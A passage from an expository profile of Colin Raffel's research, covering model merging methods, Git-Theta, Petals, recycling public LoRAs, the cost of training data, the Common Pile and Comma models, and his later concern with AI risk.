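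Matena and Raffel tested this on sets of five BERT models that other people had fine-tuned and posted on Hugging Face. On all three tasks, the merged model beat a plain average. It did about as well as running all five models and averaging their predictions, with a fifth of the computation. The method needs some of each model's training data, and computing the Fisher information takes about as much computation as training on the same examples. Tam, Bansal and Raffel (2023), in *Merging by Matching Models in Task Parameter Subspaces*, later found that using the correct answers from the data, instead of answers drawn from the model, took less computation and gave better merges. *Model Merging* (2026) still presents Fisher merging as a standard example of merging by solving an optimization problem.

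All five models in each of those tests had learned the same task. Combining models that have learned different tasks is harder, because their changes can cancel out. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam, Choshen, Raffel and Bansal, 2023) measures how far each parameter has moved from its pretrained value. It keeps the largest 20 percent of the changes in each model and resets the rest to zero. For each parameter, it adds up the remaining changes to see whether the total is positive or negative, then averages only the changes with that sign. If three models have changed a parameter by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.4, a plain average gives a change of about +0.13. TIES-Merging drops the −0.4 and gives +0.4. It then scales all the merged changes by an adjustable factor and adds them to the pretrained model.

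The table gives average scores over several tasks for two sizes of T5 and for ViT-L/14, a model that classifies images:

| | T5-Base | T5-Large | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate fine-tuned model for each task | 82.8 | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| One model trained on all the tasks together | 83.6 | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Plain average | 65.9 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging | 68.9 | 64.6 | 82.2 |
| TIES-Merging | 73.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

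TIES-Merging was the best of these merging methods, but on T5-Large it scored about 12 points below the separate models. A single T5-Large trained on all the tasks scored less than a point below them, so the model is large enough for all the tasks and the loss comes from merging. Yadav and colleagues used labeled data to tune these TIES-Merging results. With fixed settings, TIES-Merging scored only 69.7 on T5-Base, below the 73.2 of a simpler method that adds the changes together and scales the total.

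### Storing changes and sharing computers

Programmers mostly track changes to software with Git, which keeps every past version of a project. Git handles large files badly, so people usually store models with an extension called Git LFS, which saves a complete new copy of a file whenever anything in it changes. In *Git-Theta*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023) introduced an extension that treats each table of weights or list of constants in the file as a separate item and stores only the items that have changed.

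Git-Theta can also store a change in compressed form, such as a LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation". A LoRA leaves a table of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A, multiplied by a scaling factor s, to give W + sBA. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows together hold only 16,000. When two contributors have changed the same table, Git-Theta lets the user choose whether to keep either version, discard both changes or average the two.

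Kandpal and colleagues tested Git-Theta on the 3-billion-parameter version of T0. After LoRA training on one task, Git-Theta stored the new version in 0.27 gigabytes, while Git LFS needed 11.4. The saving was far smaller after fine-tuning all the parameters on one task, at 10.6 gigabytes against 11.4, and it came from ordinary compression. Over six versions, Git-Theta used 41.5 gigabytes in total. The paper lists 57.0 for Git LFS, although six copies of 11.4 gigabytes would come to 68.4. Git-Theta was slower throughout, taking nearly eight minutes to record the LoRA version, while Git LFS took under two and a half.

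Even a model that is free to download can be too big to run. At two bytes per parameter, BLOOM takes up 352 gigabytes, far more memory than any home computer's graphics card has. *Petals* (2022), by Alexander Borzunov, Dmitry Baranchuk and others, with Raffel as last author, describes a system that splits the model's layers among volunteers' computers. A user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold all the layers, and each machine passes its results to the next. The machines store intermediate results for the text so far, so they don't have to process it again for every new token. Users can also train adapters through the network and share them.

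Petals runs BLOOM at about one step per second on consumer hardware, according to *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026). At one token per step, a 200-token answer takes more than three minutes, which is slow for a chatbot but usable for research. Petals lets people run and adapt a finished model, but somebody still has to pay to pretrain it.

### Deciding which changes to accept

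None of these tools can show whether a change is good. A software test usually has a right answer, which the program either produces or doesn't. In his magazine article, Raffel quotes the computer scientist Christian Kästner, who writes that the question for a model is whether it is "'acceptable' in some form", rather than correct. Raffel argues that maintainers should spell out a model's intended uses and limits so that contributors know what to aim for. Maintainers still have to make many judgment calls, since an update can improve performance on one task and harm it on another.

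In the Git-Theta experiment, for example, training T0 on the first task slightly lowered its score on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A later merge raised that score. Whether a maintainer should have accepted the first update depends on how much each task matters, which no automatic test can determine. Git-Theta can't detect such side effects because it only checks whether the parameters have changed. Kandpal and colleagues point out that checking the model's behavior completely would require running it on every possible input.

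### Do strangers' contributions add up?

Kandpal and colleagues had noted that Hugging Face hosted more than 10,000 variants of BERT and asked what would happen if people could combine all that work. Raffel's group tested a version of this idea three years later. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 LoRAs that Hugging Face users had made for one model, Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. Researchers in earlier recycling studies had trained their own LoRAs for the purpose. The team tried to improve the model on 62 tasks, with 100 labeled examples for each.

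Most of the methods they tested use these examples to decide how much weight each LoRA should get. But anyone with 100 examples could also train a new LoRA on them, so the team made that the standard to beat:

| | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama with no further training | 46.7 |
| Plain average of 30 public LoRAs | 49.6 |
| 30 public LoRAs, with tuned weights | 65.2 |
| One new LoRA | 65.7 |
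| The new LoRA plus 30 public ones, with tuned weights | 67.5 |
| The new LoRA plus 30 random ones, with tuned weights | 67.2 |

The public LoRAs greatly improved the original model, but a single new LoRA did slightly better without them. Combining the two added about two points. For the last row, the team replaced the contents of the public LoRAs with random numbers, and almost all of the gain remained, so it probably doesn't come from what the public LoRAs had learned. Liu and colleagues suspect that merging mainly stops the new LoRA from fitting its few examples too closely, although standard ways of preventing this did not help as much.

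Merging worked better when the team used LoRAs it had trained itself on the other 61 tasks. This advantage shrank as the team removed the LoRAs that did best on the target task, until the rest were little better than random numbers. Useful transfer seems to require closely related tasks, which are rare in a public collection but easy to include in an experiment. Liu and colleagues add that LoRAs from different people may also be incompatible because they were trained differently, and that most public LoRAs have too little documentation to check this.

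This is a setback for the hope that uncoordinated work will add up. It is less damaging to the project Raffel imagined, because the people who made the 958 LoRAs weren't trying to work together on one model with shared tests and maintainers.

Merging itself has continued to improve. Several good methods need data from each model's training, which people who share models rarely release. Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, a project led from the Mila institute in Montreal with Raffel as a co-author, found a way around this for an existing method called RegMean. For each layer, RegMean looks for the table of weights W whose outputs are closest to those of the original models:

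minimize Σ average of ‖Wz − W_t z‖²

Here W_t is the table in model t, and z is an input to that layer on model t's task. The solution depends on C_t, a table of the average products of pairs of inputs. Computing C_t normally requires data, but Hameed and colleagues estimate it as C_t ≈ Δ_tᵀΔ_t, where Δ_t is the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. This works because each training step changes the weights in proportion to the layer's inputs, so the total change contains information about them.

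For a layer with a single parameter, the method reduces to an average of the models' values, each weighted by the square of its change from the pretrained value. If the pretrained value is 1.0 and two models have moved it to 1.1 and 1.3, the squares are 0.01 and 0.09, and the merged value is 1.28. A plain average would give 1.2. The estimate is only proportional to the true C_t, so the method also requires the proportionality factor to be similar for every model, which it often was in tests on an image model.

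On T5-Large, the method scored 79.8 percent, about five points above the next best method that uses no data. The team also merged three versions of the Allen Institute for AI's 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, which the institute had trained separately for mathematics, programming and following instructions. The merged model averaged 54.2, almost the same as the three original models' average of 54.1 on their own subjects, though all three came from the same developer and starting point. A rival method, TSV, did slightly better at 55.1, while plain averaging scored 49.4.

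## Toronto, openly licensed data and AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Early in 2023, Raffel applied to universities across the northeastern US and to two in Canada, McGill and Toronto. He moved to the University of Toronto that July. Raffel and Amad give two professional reasons for the move, the strength of the university and the offer of a position at the Vector Institute. Raffel also found the political climate in the US unstable. In Toronto Global's *The Vector Effect*, an undated promotional article, he calls Toronto "an outlier" among the schools he considered because doctoral students cost less to support in Canada and federal programs match grants from industry.

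His doctoral students moved with him. He holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a long-term research grant from CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. According to Davidson's interview for CIFAR, *De-risking and de-mystifying large-scale AI* (2026), the program has brought more than 140 researchers to Canada. In October 2026 the Vector Institute still listed him as associate research director.

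### What the training data would cost

In North Carolina, Raffel had worked mainly on how people could build a model together. In Toronto he also took up the question of who wrote the text that models learn from. C4, the web dataset he had helped make for T5, was built without any rule about getting permission to use the text, as were most later web datasets.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write such datasets from scratch. They chose their assumptions to keep the estimate low. Each writer produces 30 words a minute, with no time to think, research or edit, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The quality of the text plays no part. This gives

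cost = number of words ÷ (30 × 60) × $3.85

or about $2.14 per thousand words.

| Text | Estimated cost | Writing time without a break | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | $85,560 | 2.5 years | 40 million |
| Textbook | $642 | 1 week | 300,000 |
| Novel | $150 | 39 hours | 70,000 |
| Academic paper | $11 | 2.8 hours | 5,000 |

The encyclopedia's 15th edition cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times the estimate. Kandpal and Raffel write in a footnote that their own paper "took considerably longer" than the roughly two hours it would have taken at the assumed writing speed.

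Kandpal and Raffel applied the formula to 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, and compared the results with estimates of each model's training cost, including hardware, energy and, for some models, salaries. For every model, the text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 it was about 6,000, well above the range of 10 to 1,000 given in the paper's abstract. They also looked at ten organizations that train large models. For eight of them, the text would have cost more than a tenth of a year's revenue, and for three it would have cost more than the full year's revenue.

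The estimate is convincing as a minimum price for writing the text again, but it is a weaker guide to what developers owe. Many authors wrote for reasons other than money or have already been paid. The same web pages also go into many models, so developers could in principle share the cost.

Kandpal and Raffel discuss a more basic objection, that a model learns from text much as people do. Suppose a programmer reads a blog post about the Rust language, uses it to speed up an employer's software, and gets a raise. Nobody would expect the programmer to pay the blogger. Supporters of this view argue that training is therefore fair use under US copyright law, a question courts had not settled when the paper appeared. Kandpal and Raffel don't refute the analogy directly. They argue for payment because companies use an enormous amount of other people's work to build lucrative products, which may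 then compete with those people.

Another objection is that if developers had to pay for every text, only the richest could afford to train large models, an outcome Raffel has spent years trying to prevent. The paper suggests royalties, which would spread the payments over time and rise with a model's income. But few web pages identify their authors in a form a computer can read, and nobody knows an efficient way to measure what each text contributes to a model. An exact measurement would require training the model again without that text. The paper also suggests developing methods that need less data, collecting text only from people who opt in, and using text that its owners have already released for anyone to use.

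### The Common Pile

In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Raffel and more than 20 others tested whether public domain and openly licensed text is enough to train a good language model. Kandpal, Lester and Raffel contributed equally. Many of the others were from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that had received takedown demands over the Pile, an earlier dataset that included copyrighted text. The new dataset took two years to put together, according to EleutherAI, and came out in June 2025.

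The team counts text as openly licensed if its copyright holder lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. Creative Commons licenses qualify if they require only credit, or credit and sharing adapted versions on the same terms. Licenses that forbid commercial use or adaptations do not qualify. The collection also includes public domain text, such as books published in the US before 1929 and documents written by US federal employees.

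The Common Pile holds 7.6 terabytes of text, which the team rounds to eight, from 30 sources. These include research papers, program code, wikis, open textbooks, British parliamentary debates, 40 million pages of American court decisions and US patents going back to 1782. The team also transcribed more than 470,000 hours of speech from 1.1 million YouTube videos.

Finding text labeled with an open license was easier than establishing that the license was valid. People often repost others' work under a license they have no right to grant, which is known as license laundering. The team therefore used only sources where it was confident that the license information came from the copyright holder, and left out several well-known collections, including YouTube Commons. For its own YouTube transcripts, it hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material.

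To collect web pages, the team searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, the archive behind C4, for pages that mention a suitable Creative Commons license. On many of these pages, the license might cover only a photograph, so the team also checked the 1,000 websites with the most text and kept only those where the license covers everything published.

It also did not accept an open license on a whole dataset as proof that the works inside were open. Raffel's own license for the Lakh MIDI Dataset, for example, does not prove that the works in it are open.

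Kandpal and colleagues concede that the dataset probably contains some unlicensed text. They gathered the material in late 2024, and owners may have changed their licenses since. A public domain government report can also quote a book still under copyright. Many open licenses require credit, which is simple to give when passing on the dataset, but there is still no reliable way to tell which texts a model's answer draws on. A person who chose an open license years ago may never have imagined that someone would use the text to train AI. The team argues that most such licenses explicitly cover media that did not yet exist, and calls its approach a first step toward ethical data collection.

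### How good the Comma models are

The team removed badly scanned pages, toxic passages and non-English text from the raw collection, and replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders. It treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 percent of their 20-word sequences, which catches near-copies of the kind that Raffel's checksums had missed in the Lakh files.

The team also had to decide how much of each source to use. Patents were the second-largest source, but their repetitive legal wording is unlike most writing. The team trained a separate small model on each of the larger sources, then gave more weight to the sources that produced better models. It repeated the best material up to six times in a training run of a trillion tokens.

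To judge the data alone, the team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters in the same way on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The Common Pile model beat the models trained on three earlier collections of openly licensed text on every test. The model trained on FineWeb, a leading dataset of filtered web text, did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and on ARC, which uses school science questions. The Common Pile model did much worse on tests of everyday common sense such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible way to continue a short passage. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that the collection has too few personal blogs and too little about hobbies and sports, kinds of writing that people seldom license openly.

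The full-size models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, have 7 billion parameters and trained on one and two trillion tokens. Each is the average of ten versions saved near the end of training, a simple form of model merging. The team compared them with models of about the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens, mostly unlicensed:

| | Comma v0.1-1T | Comma v0.1-2T |
|---|---|---|
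| Main rivals | Llama 1, MPT, RPJ-INCITE | Llama 2, OLMo Twin, DeepSeekLLM |
| Overall result | Best on more than half of the tests | Competitive |
| Strongest on | Programming, MMLU, harder ARC questions | Programming, MMLU, easier ARC questions, social reasoning |
| Weaker on | HellaSwag, physical common sense | – |
| Most passes over any one source | About 6 | 16 |

The programming lead was wide, though a problem counted as solved if any of ten attempts worked. The larger run's result probably understates what the collection can do, because the team went through the same mixture about twice, which meant repeating some of the text sixteen times. An earlier study by Niklas Muennighoff, Raffel and others had found that training on the same text up to four times reduces quality only slightly, but sixteen is well beyond that.

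The rival models in the table all date from 2023 or 2024. As a reference point, the team also included Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens. It did better than both Comma models on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues say they cannot fairly compare their models with one trained on 18 or 36 times as many tokens. They take the gap as a reason to collect more open text.

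The project's experiments support the conclusion that open text was about as good as unlicensed text for building a model like Llama 2, which was two years old by then. That is narrower than Davidson's statement that Raffel and his collaborators "invalidated" the claim that companies need unauthorized data to keep improving the leading models. The experiments don't show that anyone could train a model like the strongest of 2026 on open text. At one trillion tokens the team was already repeating its best sources, so a run of 36 trillion would need either far more open text or methods for learning more from each document.

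### Web text and synthetic text

Raffel has also worked on large datasets that don't select text by license. He co-authored FineWeb (2024), Hugging Face's collection of about 15 trillion tokens of filtered English web text, and FineWeb2, which extends the approach to more than a thousand languages and appeared in the same month as the Common Pile. He is also an author of SmolLM2, a 2025 family of small language models trained largely on web text of this kind.

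The projects share people and methods. Guilherme Penedo and Loubna Ben Allal of Hugging Face worked on both FineWeb and the Common Pile. The Common Pile team copied its small-model test from FineWeb and adapted SmolLM2's method for selecting program code. Kandpal and colleagues describe FineWeb as current best practice for training data, but also as unlicensed. They point out that its open license covers the collection and leaves the copyright in each page with its author. They don't discuss why some of them work on both kinds of dataset, but the two serve different parts of Raffel's program. FineWeb gives outsiders the kind of data that large companies keep to themselves, and the Common Pile is used to test how much developers would lose by training only on text they have permission to use.

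Another way to stretch a limited supply of text is to have a model rewrite it. Raffel had already worked with Ajay Patel and Chris Callison-Burch on DataDreamer, a 2024 tool for generating synthetic data. In 2026 the three introduced FineInstructions, which uses templates based on real user requests to turn web documents into questions and answers. Models pretrained on these pairs gave better free-form answers than models pretrained on the same number of tokens of ordinary text. T5 had mixed labeled tasks into its pretraining, and FineInstructions goes further by making all of pretraining resemble how people use a chatbot. The answers still come from documents that somebody wrote, so the method doesn't settle the question of permission. The Common Pile leaves out text generated by language models that learned from unlicensed data, because it is unclear whether anyone can validly license that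 text.

### From efficiency to risk

Raffel's public writing in his first year in Toronto was mostly about method. In the December essay *A New Alchemy*, Raffel (2023) argues that building language models had become a field separate from deep learning. Deep learning researchers designed networks and training methods. People in the new field mostly took those as given, expected one model to handle nearly any task, and tried to control it by changing their prompts. The title refers to a 2017 speech in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared deep learning to alchemy, because researchers had found working techniques through trial and error, without much rigor.

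Raffel had been a newcomer during an earlier change of this kind. He started his doctorate in 2012, as deep learning was displacing methods with mathematical guarantees. At his first conference talk, an audience member complained about his convolutional neural networks, calling them "convoluted". He promised himself that he would not resist when his own field gave way to another, but he admitted in the essay that he was finding this hard. He still cringed at methods that use far more computing power just to avoid changing a model's parameters.

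His main example was few-shot prompting, in which the user includes a few worked examples with each request and the model has to process them again every time. In 2022 his group had argued that fine-tuning a small part of the model once was cheaper and more accurate. Most people kept prompting, and he concedes that they weren't entirely wrong, since other researchers were making large models cheaper to run. He advises people in his position to bring their older knowledge and standards of rigor into the new field.

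Raffel returns to the subject two years later in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (2025). He divides developers by whether they work on architecture, pretraining data, later training, engineering or prompts, and jokes that each camp considers its own work the most important. He thinks this division of labor holds back progress. People who filter pretraining data, for example, could choose it with the later stages of training in mind. He mentions researchers who study near-term and long-term risks only at the end, as camps "less focused on capabilities".

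In April 2025, Raffel and Amad described machine learning as so expensive to develop that only the wealthiest companies can afford it, which could leave very few people with the power to shape it. Raffel said that something so powerful and widespread "shouldn't be controlled by a tiny minority". In 2021 he had argued for community-built models largely on practical grounds, but by 2025 he was making a political argument for the same research, about who gets a say in the technology.

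In the CIFAR interview of May 2026, Raffel says that concern about concentration of power originally motivated him, but that "my worries have broadened" as AI has become more capable, and that his group now works more on reducing risks. Davidson reports that Raffel is wary of society relying too much on language models, and believes that handing them more and more work and thinking could lead to existential problems if the trend continued far enough. Raffel also holds that existential risks and more ordinary social harms often stem from the same technical problems. If so, work on stopping today's chatbots from ignoring their instructions would also help with far more capable systems. This argument applies less to overreliance, which could grow even if every model did exactly what people asked.

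Raffel names no papers on risk in the interview, and the work that best fits the description predates the change he describes. In 2022 Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Raffel showed that language models are much more likely to repeat a passage word for word if it occurs many times in their training data, so removing duplicates helps keep private information from leaking. In 2023 Haikang Deng and Raffel published *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, which uses a second, smaller model to steer a language model away from toxic text as it writes. The Common Pile deals with harm to authors, and its filters for toxic text and personal details address some risks to other people. Raffel lists "identifying and mitigating risks" among his lab's three research problems, alongside decentralized development and more efficient training, but his best-known work of 2025 and 2026 is mostly on the other two.

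The new concern is in tension with the older one. People who want to run scams or break into computers can also download an open model, and its developer cannot take it back. They can train away its safeguards too, and the fine-tuning methods that Raffel's group helped develop reduce the computing power this takes. The maintainers in his open-source proposal could refuse a dangerous change, but they could not stop someone from making it in their own copy of the model.

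Raffel doesn't answer this objection in the CIFAR interview or in his 2023 and 2025 essays. The objection is weak in the case of the Comma models, because they are no more capable than other models that were already free to download. It would matter much more if community projects caught up with the leading companies, because openness would then spread a model's most dangerous uses as well as control over it.
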